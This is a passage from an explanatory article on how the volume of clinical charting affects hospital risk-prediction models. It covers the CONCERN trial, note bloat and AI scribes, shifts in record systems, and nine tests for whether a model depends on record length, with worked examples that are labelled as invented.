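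The analysis covered 60,893 stays of more than 24 hours by adults. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025, and the summary in Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* gives the same main percentages as the 2024 preprint, which has the full results:

| Outcome | Score shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
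| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (hazard) | 0.532 to 0.778 |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 0.914 (length) | 0.902 to 0.926 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (hazard) | 0.861 to 0.993 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (hazard) | 1.093 to 1.426 |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.843 (hazard) | 0.658 to 1.080 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2,544 | 2,234 | 0.986 (odds) | 0.929 to 1.047 |

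The hazard ratio for death corresponds to a 35.6% lower death rate on units with the score than on the other units. On units with the score, 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% on the others. NEJM Journal Watch calculates from these percentages that hospitals would need to use the score for 250 admissions to prevent one death.

The 24.9% increase in unplanned transfers to intensive care could be a benefit or a drawback. Rossetti and colleagues regard early transfer as a chance to treat patients in time. In *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation*, Liu advises hospitals to expand intensive care before adopting such a system. The raw figures amount to about 18 more transfers and 40 fewer deaths per 10,000 admissions. Columbia Technology Ventures' *Clinical decision support system using artificial intelligence*, a page offering the software for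 licensing, wrongly lists fewer unplanned transfers among the trial's results.

The reported reduction in length of stay is also wrong, or at least unexplained. The preprint gives it as 11.2%, but a ratio of 0.914 means that stays were 8.6% shorter, or about 15 hours. The average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours give the same ratio, and the confidence interval of 7.4% to 9.8% excludes 11.2%. The preprint doesn't show how the larger figure was calculated, and Liu's summary of the published paper also pairs 11.2% with a ratio of 0.91.

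### Which deaths the trial counted

Rossetti and colleagues say the 181 and 265 deaths include only those that were a patient's first negative event. The other figures confirm this, because in the group with the score, the deaths, arrests, sepsis cases, transfers and 30,754 live discharges add up to exactly the group's total of 33,024, and the usual-care figures do the same for theirs. A patient who developed sepsis and later died therefore counts as a sepsis case, not as a death.

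This could make the score look better than it is, because the score led to more transfers and deaths after a transfer do not count. However, it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. At the usual-care rates, the group with the score would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers than that. Even if all 58 extra patients had died in intensive care, more than half of the gap in deaths would remain. Sepsis and cardiac arrest, which also remove later deaths from the count, were less common in the group with the score.

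Excluding patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any trial event could also bias the results. If a red icon prompts a doctor to discuss resuscitation and the patient then chooses such an order, the patient's later death is not counted. The score could then appear to reduce deaths without anyone living longer. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but comparing all deaths in the two groups, including those of excluded patients, would show whether it did.

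The groups also differed slightly. The usual-care group had 12 intensive care units, compared with nine in the other group, and its patients had somewhat more long-term illness. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the hazard ratio for death (from 0.636 to 0.644) but raised the ratio for sepsis from 0.823 to 0.925, so the sepsis finding depends much more on whether the adjustment was right.

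### What the score added

Despite these reservations, the trial is good evidence that showing teams this score improved outcomes in these hospitals. It does not show that charting patterns work better than vital signs, because no unit received a different score for comparison.

Trials of other warning systems have been less successful. None of the five studies in *Vital sign-based Early Warning Scores in low- and middle-income countries*, a 2026 review, found a significant difference in mortality. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (2013), 10.4% of patients with an alert died, compared with 1.2% of the others, but notifying a nurse did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. CONCERN may have done better because it passes a nurse's worry on to the rest of the team, while the earlier system may often have alerted nurses to risks they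 already knew about.

The trial also cannot show how much of the benefit came from the amount of charting, because the model uses other information too, and staff on the units with the score received training, posters and pocket cards. To measure how much the charting counts add to the model's predictions, researchers would have to compare the full model with a version that leaves them out. To find out how much the counts contribute to saving lives, they would have to run both versions on wards.

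### Expert judgement or charting habit

CONCERN's developers answer the charge that it measures an artefact by arguing that charting beyond the required minimum is a decision. A nurse who makes an extra check at 3 am has usually noticed something, such as unusual pallor or blood pressure that recovers slowly after the patient turns over. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says that the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions of nurses' data inputs". On this view, removing charting patterns from a model discards the judgement of the people who spend the most time with patients.

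When the developers tried out a prototype with 17 nurses and six physicians, several participants said that the patterns matched how they worked. Some also pointed out that nurses often enter readings later, in batches. The developers argue that software can detect batch entry and that a window of several hours captures late entries. But a late entry cannot raise the score until the nurse makes it, and nurses may fall furthest behind on charting when a patient is deteriorating.

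Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins who was not an author of the trial, makes a similar point in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*. She adds that charting varies between hospitals, between units and between nurses on the same unit. Other people can also prompt extra entries, such as a relative who fetches the nurse or a medical student who asks for more information.

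In their framework, the developers say that a model should account for local rules and habits, and they acknowledge that analysts cannot always tell an expert's actions from an inexperienced nurse's. If the ward in the earlier example began to require readings every two hours, the worried nurse's 12 sets a day would look like routine care. The trial did not test such a change.

### When staff know that the software reads their charting

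Using the score can change the charting that produces it. If extra checks turn a patient yellow, other staff may see the icon and start checking more often too. The software counts their entries as further signs of concern, so the patient may stay yellow partly because of the first yellow score. The reverse can happen when staff check a green patient less often. The 2021 protocol recognises that clinicians might overlook green patients, and the training encouraged them not to treat the score as definitive.

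Nurses could also make extra entries on purpose to get a doctor's attention. Gleason suggests that the system may encourage nurses to show their worry this way, and that doing so may be more effective. That would help a patient whose nurse had struggled to get a response. But if nurses did it for many patients, the score would no longer pick out those at greatest risk.

The developers anticipated that charting might change, and partly for this reason they originally planned to release a new version of the model every three months. On their advisory board's recommendation, they instead checked the model's performance at the first health system before starting at the second, and decided that it needed no update. This gives some reassurance about accuracy, but it does not show whether nurses charted differently. The trial's design makes that simple to check by comparing the number and timing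 of entries on units with and without the score.

The software also emails the team if the volume of data for any variable is unusually high or low. These emails could alert the team to a sudden change in charting rules, but someone would still have to decide whether to retrain the model.

### Later evaluations

Since the trial, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2025) have applied the modelling approach to data from 208 US hospitals and found that charting patterns predicted deterioration there too. Columbia University's page describes this validation as independent, although Rossetti and Kenrick Cato, who lead the CONCERN project, are among the authors. The study tested prediction, so it does not show that displaying a score would save lives in those hospitals.

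Two analyses of the trial data looked at patients who went to intensive care. One covered 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer and found lower mortality among patients from wards with the score. This could happen even if the score helped nobody, because the score may lead staff to transfer patients who are less ill. If 30 of 100 transferred patients die, and staff then also transfer 25 healthier patients of whom one dies, mortality among transferred patients falls from 30% to about 25%. The other analysis found that patients with sepsis were more likely to survive if they reached intensive care soon after their score rose, but it included only 54 patients.

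Lee, Cato and colleagues (2025) checked for differences between groups of patients in *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. Clinicians opened the detailed screen about equally often regardless of a patient's sex, race, ethnicity or primary language. The effect on mortality was consistent across most groups but larger for patients whose primary language was not English, with a hazard ratio of 0.419 (confidence interval 0.287 to 0.610). A score based on nurses' observations might help most when patients have difficulty describing their symptoms, but a result from one of several subgroups could also be due to chance.

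The score could still be less accurate for some groups than others, even with equal use and a similar effect on deaths. If nurses check one group less often than another equally ill group, the first will tend to receive lower scores. The developers adjusted the colours for demographic disparities, but the right adjustment may differ between hospitals. They are now studying the system's fairness and performance across five health systems, with funding until January 2027.

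## When charting changes but patients do not

The template in the invented hospital lengthened every note at once without changing the patients. Real charting changes more slowly, but sometimes by a lot. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls this kind of change a clinical presence shift, in which clinicians change when and what they record, while the patients and the link between their condition and the outcome stay the same. Real patients change too, so studies of real records can only approximate this, and researchers adjust for whatever measures of illness they have.

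### Longer notes, mostly from old text

*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) measured 2.7 million outpatient notes from an academic medical centre in Oregon. Between 2009 and 2018, while the centre kept the same record software, the median note grew by 60%, from 401 words to 642. The increase was 50% in primary care and 84% in adult specialties.

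More complicated patients could explain some of this growth. Notes still grew by 2.4% a year, or about 24% over nine years, after adjusting for the billing level of the visit, the number of earlier visits and several other factors. But billing level is an imperfect control, because US billing rules at the time partly tied it to what the clinician documented.

Note length also depended on who wrote the note. Trainees wrote notes 26% longer than those of other clinicians. Notes were 1.8% longer for each year later that a clinician had joined the hospital, so a clinician who joined in 2018 would write about 26% more than a similar colleague who joined in 2005. Staff turnover alone would therefore lengthen the hospital's notes.

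Much of the added text repeated earlier notes. The share of a note that matched the same author's previous note word for word rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. At the median note lengths, that leaves about 209 new words per note in 2009 and 265 in 2018, so new writing would account for less than a quarter of the 241 extra words. This estimate is rough because the researchers could measure repetition only where the same author had written the patient's previous note.

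Grattan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their intensive care unit. Between 2017 and 2022, the median note by a resident doctor grew by 21%, from 9,196 to 11,092 characters. The copied share rose from 42% to 56%, while the share that residents typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. On these figures, a typical note got longer but contained about 650 fewer characters of new writing. Senior doctors' notes grew by only 2%.

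Workload may have contributed, as residents wrote longer notes on days when they had more notes to write. The reported correlation of 0.86 is surprisingly high for individual notes, and would make more sense if it referred to all the text a resident wrote in a day. Copying also carried mistakes forward. A reviewer checked the copied text in 173 notes against orders, results and medication records, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes.

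Rule changes do not reliably reverse the growth in note length. US billing changes in 2021 aimed to reduce documentation, but *Two years after coding changes sought to decrease documentation, notes remain bloated*, from Epic Research, reports that the average outpatient note grew from 4,628 to 5,002 characters between May 2020 and April 2023. About 40% of clinicians did shorten their notes, according to Fox in *Epic Research shows note bloat increased by 8%*. *I had not time to make it shorter* used data on 130,079 physicians from early 2021 and found that those who shortened their notes mainly cut copied and templated text. A shorter note may therefore contain just as much new information about the patient.

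### From 10% to 13.5%

Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the log-odds of an outcome each time the number of words doubles. Growth from 401 to 642 words is 0.68 of a doubling:

0.5 × log₂(642/401) = 0.34

A patient with a 10% risk has odds of 0.111. Adding 0.34 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 1.40, which gives 0.156, or a risk of 13.5%. For 1,000 such patients, the model now predicts 135 outcomes when 100 will occur. A hospital that offers extra follow-up to anyone above 12% would now offer it to all of them instead of none.

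Every patient's log-odds rise by the same 0.34, which worsens calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged. A hospital that monitors only the AUROC would therefore miss the problem.

Whether a shift is uniform depends partly on how the model uses length. If a template adds 240 words to every note, the shift is uniform for a model that uses raw word counts, but not for this model, which uses doublings of length. A note that grows from 240 to 480 words gains 0.5, while one that grows from 960 to 1,200 gains 0.16. As a result, some patients with short notes will overtake patients whose notes were already long.

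Uneven shifts also arise when only some staff change how they write. Suppose the scores of people with and without the outcome follow two normal curves on the log-odds scale, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with means one unit apart. The AUROC is then 0.76. If a random half of all notes double in length, and this adds 0.5 to their scores, the AUROC falls only to 0.754, because the addition is small compared with the spread of the scores.

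A charting change lowers the AUROC more if it mainly affects healthier patients. Suppose staff adopt a tool that doubles note length, and use it for 60% of the people who will not have the outcome but only 20% of those who will. If its use is otherwise unrelated to the scores, the AUROC falls to about 0.71, because the tool mostly raises the scores of people who will stay well.

### AI scribes

An AI scribe is software that listens to the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, studied 10,344 visits to one US emergency department, where doctors chose for each patient whether to use a scribe. Notes averaged 9,442 characters with a scribe and 11,087 without. Adjusting for age, urgency, number of diagnoses, care area and doctor reduced the difference to 690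 characters. Much of the raw gap arose because doctors used the scribe more often for younger and less urgent patients.

Sicker patients still had longer notes. After the same adjustment, notes for patients in the second most urgent of five triage levels were 4,451 characters longer than notes for those in the fourth, so the scribe's effect was small compared with that of illness. Notes from the triage and lobby area were 3,502 characters shorter than notes from the main department for patients at the same triage level. A hospital that moved some patients from one area to the other could therefore change the length of their notes by more than the 1,988-character difference between the third and fourth triage levels.

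*Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* (Stults, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared the three months before and after a Californian health system gave AI scribes to selected clinicians. Among the 92 clinicians with data, the average progress note grew from 5,683 to 5,961 characters, while the time spent on notes per appointment fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes. Notes grew by 7% in primary care and 3% in medical specialties. The study had no comparison group, so other changes over those months could have contributed.

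*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference. The study compared 20,302 annual check-ups in Massachusetts, matching patients on age, sex, race and earlier depression. Notes averaged 13,629 characters with an AI scribe and 7,932 without a scribe during the same period. Notes by human scribes were the longest, averaging 16,252 characters.

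The table applies the same invented weight of 0.5 per doubling to these differences, treating characters as proportional to words.

| Difference in charting | Ratio of note lengths | A 10% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon outpatient notes, 2018 against 2009 | 1.60 | 13.5% |
| Oregon outpatient notes, trainee against other clinician | 1.26 | 11.6% |
| Residents' intensive care notes, 2022 against 2017 | 1.21 | 11.3% |
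| Massachusetts check-ups, AI scribe against none | 1.72 | 14.1% |
| Californian clinics, after against before AI scribes | 1.05 | 10.3% |
| Emergency department, AI scribe against none (adjusted) | 0.94 | 9.6% |

A developer therefore cannot correct for scribes with one standard figure, because even the direction of the change depends on the clinic and on what clinicians did before.

Castro and colleagues also come closest to measuring how scribes affect a model's output. They used GPT-4o to rate the symptoms in each note from 0 to 10 in six areas of mental functioning. Ratings were higher in all six areas for notes written with an AI scribe, averaging about 2.3 versus 1.7 without one. Yet patients in both groups had the same mean score, 1.2, on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire.

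Length cannot fully explain the higher ratings, because the longer notes by human scribes averaged only 1.9. AI scribes may record complaints that clinicians would leave out, in which case the higher ratings could be more accurate. The PHQ-9 covers only depression, so the groups could still have differed in other symptoms.

Diagnosis codes moved the other way, with clinicians entering a depression code at 9% of visits with an AI scribe and 12% of visits without one. A model that uses the notes could therefore rate the scribe group as having more symptoms, while one that counts depression codes could rate the same group as healthier. Slightly fewer patients in the scribe group already had a recent depression code (17% against 20%), which may explain part of the difference. Billing data may also shift. UCSF reports higher billing among physicians who adopted scribes, but it is unclear whether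 they provided more services or coded the same services differently.

None of these studies tests a deployed risk model before and after scribes are introduced. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* warns that scribes' errors and omissions could spread into such models, but does not measure the effect. An experiment on a different task, summarisation, helps separate the effect of length from that of content. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) added text to the records of 300 hospital patients and asked language models to summarise each stay. The added text was AI summaries of earlier notes, passages copied from those notes or template filler, all of the same length.

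When added text made up half of the record, AI summaries lowered the rated accuracy of the main model's output by 0.47 points on a five-point scale compared with copied passages. Copied passages and filler had little effect on the output. Having an AI reword the copied notes made no difference, so the harm came from the content of the AI summaries.

The researchers also inserted possible diagnoses that the rest of the record did not mention. The main model repeated 25% of them when they were conditions that often accompany the patient's main illness, and 16% when they were not. A clinician who checked 24 of the insertions judged only 14 to be unsupported, so these are not exact rates for false diagnoses. Still, a risk model that looks for any mention of a disease would be exposed to the same errors.

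### A change of record system

New software can abruptly change the data a model receives. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the real year of each stay in MIMIC-III, which is not available in the public version. They used the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive care stays to predict death in the unit. For each of 181 measurements, the models received the value, whether staff had recorded it that hour, and the time since they had last recorded it.

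In 2008 the hospital replaced its intensive care record system, and the new one used different item codes. Heart rate went from item 211 to 220045. A model trained on the old codes would receive no heart rate for any new patient, although nurses were still measuring it. Smaller changes happened without new software, as in 2004, when staff suddenly began to record one blood pressure item more often.

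The researchers retrained each model every year on all earlier data and tested it on the next year. The AUROC of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year. When clinical experts grouped equivalent items under one name, the largest fall was 0.06. Most of the fall therefore came from how the system labelled the data, not from changes in patients. The experiment does not isolate the effect of record volume, because the models lost both the measured values and the evidence that staff had taken the measurements.

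Ordinary testing, which mixes all the years together and splits patients at random, would have hidden the problem. Tested that way, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 on the original items, compared with an average of 0.76 when it had to predict future years. Nestor and colleagues also cite a study of kidney injury models over nine years, in which the models continued to rank patients nearly as well but their calibration worsened. A uniform shift would produce that pattern, but so would a change in how common kidney injury was.

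### Regions where doctors see patients more often

More frequent care gives doctors more chances to record a diagnosis. Wennberg, Staiger and colleagues (2013), in *Observational intensity bias associated with illness adjustment*, examined 5.15 million people aged 65 to 99 in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, across 306 regions. They measured how intensively each region observes its patients by counting doctors' visits in the last six months of life among people who had died the year before.

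The average number of visits ranged from 10 to 59 across regions. It did not correlate with regional death rates after adjustment for age, sex and race. But it explained 46% to 53% of the regional variation in how ill people appeared from their recorded diagnoses, depending on which of three standard measures the researchers used.

Recording more diagnoses can make a region's care look better than it is. In the fifth of regions with the most visits, 50.0 people per 1,000 died, compared with 51.0 in the fifth with the fewest. After adjustment for the Charlson index, a score based on recorded diagnoses, the rates were 46.4 and 56.3, so mortality appeared 18% lower where doctors saw patients most. People there had more diagnoses on file, which raised their expected number of deaths. A prediction model that relies on diagnoses would similarly overestimate risk in regions with many visits and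 underestimate it in regions with few.

The argument depends on death rates being a fair measure of illness. If frequent visits kept sicker people alive, regions with equal death rates could still differ in health. Wennberg and colleagues describe an earlier study of people who moved, which makes this less likely to be the full explanation. People who moved to regions with more intensive care had more visits and tests and received more diagnoses than those who moved to regions with less intensive care, but death rates over the next three years were similar.

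### How a thin record becomes a low risk

Recording also differs between groups within one hospital. In *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) counted measurements in the first 24 hours of intensive care, adjusting for a severity score and demographic factors. White patients averaged 34.2 blood pressure readings, Black patients 32.8 and Hispanic patients 32.4. Age made more difference for some measurements. Patients over 65 had 12.2 temperature readings, compared with 9.7 for those aged 18 to 30. Laboratory tests, by contrast, became less frequent with age.

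A model given only these counts and the gaps in recording predicted death in the next 12 hours with an AUROC of 0.76. A model given the measured values and patient characteristics reached 0.85, and adding the counts and gaps raised this only to 0.86.

The ethnic differences are too small to change a prediction much by themselves. With a coefficient of 0.5 per doubling of blood pressure readings, a 10% risk for a White patient would become about 9.7% for an equally ill Hispanic patient. The age gap in temperature readings would have a larger effect, lowering a 10% risk for an older patient to 8.6% for a young adult. The severity adjustment is also imperfect, since the severity score depends on recorded measurements.

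People who cannot get care may have much larger gaps in their records. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (2024) compared the health records of people in a US research programme with their own reports of nearly 30 conditions. The records were less reliable for people who had delayed care or had trouble affording it. A model that predicted type 2 diabetes also had lower sensitivity for them, so it missed a larger share of those who developed the disease.

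Suppose 1,000 people have almost nothing on file. Of these, 900 are healthy and have a 2% risk of a serious illness. The other 100 are already unwell but cannot afford to see a doctor, and their risk is 20%. Together they will have 38 cases, so a model that uses only these near-empty records gives everyone a risk of 3.8%. That is calibrated for the 1,000 overall, but it is less than a fifth of the true risk for the 100 who are unwell. If a clinic contacts only people with a predicted risk above 10%, it will contact none of those 100.

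Testing the model may not reveal the error if the outcome it predicts is a recorded diagnosis. Someone who develops diabetes but never has a blood test counts as not having it, so the model's low prediction appears correct. If the clinic then gives people with low scores later appointments, it delays the visit at which someone might have recorded the disease.

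## Tests that show whether a model depends on record volume

Ordinary testing within one hospital can miss a model's dependence on record volume. Nine other tests check for it directly, starting with simple counts and ending with data from another hospital. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of how to detect misleading cues in data, lists four approaches: measuring performance, altering the input, explaining predictions and causal analysis. The nine tests mostly use the first two.

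### 1. Compare volume by outcome

Evaluators can choose the prediction time and count each patient's words, notes, entries and tests over the same number of hours before it. They can then compare the medians for patients who did and did not go on to have the outcome, separately for each ward and type of note.

The windows have to be equal because people with the outcome often stay much longer than people without it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that scores each patient every 15 minutes. The median stay was 6.8 days for patients with sepsis and 4.7 hours for the others.

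A clear gap in record volume between patients with and without the outcome is a reason for concern if it remains over equal time windows and within individual wards. It shows that volume could help a model, but not that a particular model uses it. Total word counts can also hide a gap, since longer nursing notes may cancel out shorter notes by doctors.

### 2. Fit a length-only baseline

A length-only baseline is a model that receives only measures of record volume. It is a partial-input baseline, which language researchers use to check whether part of an input is enough to predict the answer. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. Researchers choose which part to keep, reduce every training and test example to that part, then train a new model from scratch and test it on the reduced examples. A length-only baseline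 should allow for a curved relationship between volume and risk, because risk may fall and then rise as entries accumulate.

In an invented example, a model predicts death from the notes of a patient's first day in hospital. Age, the logarithm of note length and the model's score each follow a normal curve, with the same spread among patients who die and those who survive. Patients who die are higher on average by 0.5 standard deviations for age, 0.6 for length and 0.9 for the score. A single predictor with a gap of d has

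AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard normal curve below x. Length alone therefore has an AUROC of Φ(0.6/√2) = 0.66, compared with 0.74 for the notes model. This is a warning, because a word count gets much of the way to the model's performance.

Accurate prediction from length alone does not prove that the notes model uses length. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. On the main dataset, a model that saw only one of the sentences was right 70% of the time, and a model that saw both was right 91% of the time. The researchers then edited the sentence that the first model had not seen, in 600 examples, to change the correct answer. The model that saw both sentences got at least 75% right for seven of the eight kinds of edit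 and 42% for the remaining kind, so it mostly used the edited sentence even though it could have ignored it. Similarly, a hospital model could get its accuracy from diagnoses and oxygen needs even if note length would have predicted death fairly well.

A model can still depend on record length when length alone has a low AUROC, because length may predict the outcome only in combination with another variable. Suppose two wards each have 100 patients with long notes and 100 with short ones. On one ward, 20% of patients with long notes die, compared with 10% of those with short notes. On the other ward, the figures are reversed. Overall, 15% die in both length groups, so length alone has an AUROC of 0.5, but a model that uses both length and ward reaches 0.60.

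Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with sentence pairs. They hid the answer in a code that could be read only from both sentences together, so a model that saw both could be right every time. On the original data, a model that saw only one sentence solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong when it was also given a single noun from the other sentence.

### 3. Compare nested models

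One test compares four models on the same patients. The first uses only demographic details, and the other three add record volume, record content or both. In the invented example, age is unrelated to record length and the notes model's score within each outcome group, while those two predictors have a correlation of 0.6.

| Inputs (invented example) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.64 |
| Age and note length | 0.71 |
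| Age and the notes model's score | 0.77 |
| Age, note length and the notes model's score | 0.77 |

For unrelated predictors, the combined gap is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, so age and length together have a gap of √(0.5² + 0.6²) = 0.78 and an AUROC of Φ(0.78/√2) = 0.71. Adding the score raises the AUROC to 0.77, so the notes contribute something that length does not. If the AUROC had stayed at 0.71, the notes model would have added nothing to age and word count.

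In the last two rows, record length adds almost nothing once the score is in the model. This may be because the score already reflects record length, so the result doesn't show that length is irrelevant.

*Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes* (Hsu, Karnwal and colleagues, 2020) compares models trained on notes, on structured data and on both, using MIMIC-III. Notes generally predicted readmission within 30 days better than structured data did. For death in hospital, predicted from the first 24 hours of data, logistic regression on structured data alone had an AUROC of 0.892, and adding notes barely improved it.

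The structured data already included much information about record volume. For each of 767 variables, the researchers calculated six statistics over seven parts of the available period. One of these statistics was the number of measurements, which gives 5,369 counts. The study therefore does not show how much of the 0.892 came from the measured values and how much from how often staff took measurements. To find out, a developer would have to add the counts as a separate step.

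Length probably does not explain why the notes helped predict readmission, because Hsu and colleagues' two main methods scaled or averaged the text, which removes most of the effect of length. More text also did not mean better predictions, since a model trained only on discharge summaries did better than one trained on all the notes, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.219 compared with 0.155. This measure summarises the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, across all thresholds. Hsu and colleagues preferred it because AUROC can change little when the outcome is rare, even if false alarms rise sharply, so a nested comparison should report both measures.

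### 4. Replace every word with one neutral token

Researchers can test whether a model depends on record length by replacing every word in the training and test records with the same token, keeping the number of tokens unchanged, and retraining the model from scratch. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in language models and their data, describes masking, dropping or shuffling words as partial-input baselines. Unlike a model built on counts, the retrained model has the same padding, truncation and internal structure as the original, so its performance shows how much that design can learn from length.

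An AUROC well above 0.5 is a reason for concern. In ISeeU2, where most padding zeros moved the prediction towards survival, this test would measure how well the network could predict death from padding alone.

A result of 0.5 may only reflect the network's design. If a network averages the numbers representing its words, every neutral record has the same average whatever its length. With real notes, the same network could still pick up length indirectly, for example from template phrases that appear only in long notes. Leaving headings and line breaks in the neutral records causes the opposite problem, because the test then measures the template as well as the length. The test also requires retraining the model on neutral text, because the existing model was not trained on such records and its scores for them mean little.

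### 5. Compare people with similar volume

One test pairs each person who had the outcome with every person who did not have it but whose record is about as long. The AUROC within these pairs is the share in which the person with the outcome has the higher score. If it is close to 0.5, the model can hardly tell the two groups apart except by record length or something closely related to it.

In the invented example, the gap in scores between patients with notes of equal length is

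(0.9 − 0.6 × 0.6) / √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.675

which gives an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.74 for all patients. The model still ranks patients reasonably well when length is constant, so it is more than a word counter.

The drop from 0.74 to 0.68 does not show that the model uses length. One model might add points for every hundred words, while another might base its score on words such as "intubated", which are more common in the notes of sicker patients, whose notes are also longer. Both models' scores could have a correlation of 0.6 with length and the same AUROC of 0.68. Test 6 would distinguish the two models because it changes a record's length without changing its content.

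A model's measured performance can depend on which patients it is tested on. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the Epic model on 198,494 hospital encounters. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of these involved sepsis. The overall AUROC therefore includes many easy comparisons between a patient who went home and one who was admitted. These groups differ in illness as well as record length, so the drop does not measure the effect of record volume alone.

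Researchers can also hold volume constant by cutting the text. When Hsu and colleagues compared types of notes, they sampled them down to the same length and averaged the results of ten samples. Discharge summaries were still the most useful for predicting readmission, and nursing notes for predicting death.

If the record-length bands are wide, length still varies within them, but narrow bands may contain too few people with the outcome. Developers should also avoid comparing precision or F1 between bands, because both depend on how common the outcome is.

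### 6. Add text that contains no new information

An evaluator can test the finished model by adding a copy of an existing note or some neutral sentences to each record in a sample. The evaluator then measures the change in log-odds as the added text grows, and counts how many people cross the threshold at which staff would act. Scores that rise or fall steadily with the amount of added text are strong evidence that the model responds to length.

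This test is closer to an experiment than the comparisons between patients are. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of how AI judges find errors in AI agents' work, applies the same logic. It moves a suspected cue but leaves the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue. It also measures accuracy, because a judge can depend on a cue without following it in a predictable direction. Similarly, added text might make a risk model's scores less accurate even if the average score stays the same.

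Adding duplicates, as Liu and colleagues did, changes more than a record's length, so developers should start with records well below the input limit and try several kinds of added text. If a language model's answers vary between runs, developers should score each version of a record several times.

Developers can also check whether the test itself works. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) proposes a way to do this for image models. The researchers build training sets in which a suspected cue has a weaker or stronger link with the label, train a model on each, and then alter the cue in test images. If the test works, predictions should change most in the model trained on the strongest link. Developers could do the same with note length by leaving some patients out of the training set to weaken or strengthen its link with the outcome.

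### 7. Move the prediction time before staff suspected the outcome

For each patient, one test uses only the predictions made before the first recorded sign that staff suspected the outcome, such as an order for a blood culture. A steep fall in AUROC suggests that the model relied on signs of staff suspicion. Running the length-only baseline with the same cut-off shows whether the predictive value of record volume also came from the period after that sign.

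In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues applied this test to the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. They used 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. For comparison, they built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, leaving out clinicians' orders.

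| Scores included | AUROC, Epic model | AUROC, model without orders |
|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | – |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before the first order that suggested suspicion | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The orders were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate (a blood test used when sepsis is suspected). In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before any such order, the Epic model ranked patients no better than chance. Becker's Hospital Review quotes Jenna Wiens, one of the study's authors, who suspected that some of the model's data unintentionally reflected clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. It also reports Epic's reply that other organisations had published evidence of benefits to patients.

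The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 has more than one cause. The model without orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so an earlier cut-off makes prediction harder even when no clues from orders are lost. The median patient with sepsis had 79 orders on file when they met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of suspicion. Kamran and colleagues tried to allow for this by dividing sepsis patients into fifths by number of orders, and found that the Epic model did worse with the earlier cut-off in every fifth. But they compared each fifth with all the patients without sepsis, so they were not comparing people with equally full records.

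The number of scores may also have affected the results, because the researchers used each patient's highest score. The median stay was 268 hours for patients with sepsis and 86 hours for the others. With a score every 20 minutes, that is about 804 scores compared with 258. If every score were a random number, a patient with 804 scores would have a higher maximum than a patient with 258 scores 804/(804 + 258) = 76% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.76.

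Counting only the scores from before sepsis reverses the advantage. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, which allows for about 15 scores. If the comparison still used all 258 scores for patients without sepsis, random scores would give an AUROC of 15/(15 + 258), or about 0.05. Real scores for the same patient tend to be similar, so the true effect is much smaller, but the difference in counts could help explain an AUROC below 0.5. A fairer comparison uses scores from both groups at the same number of hours after admission.

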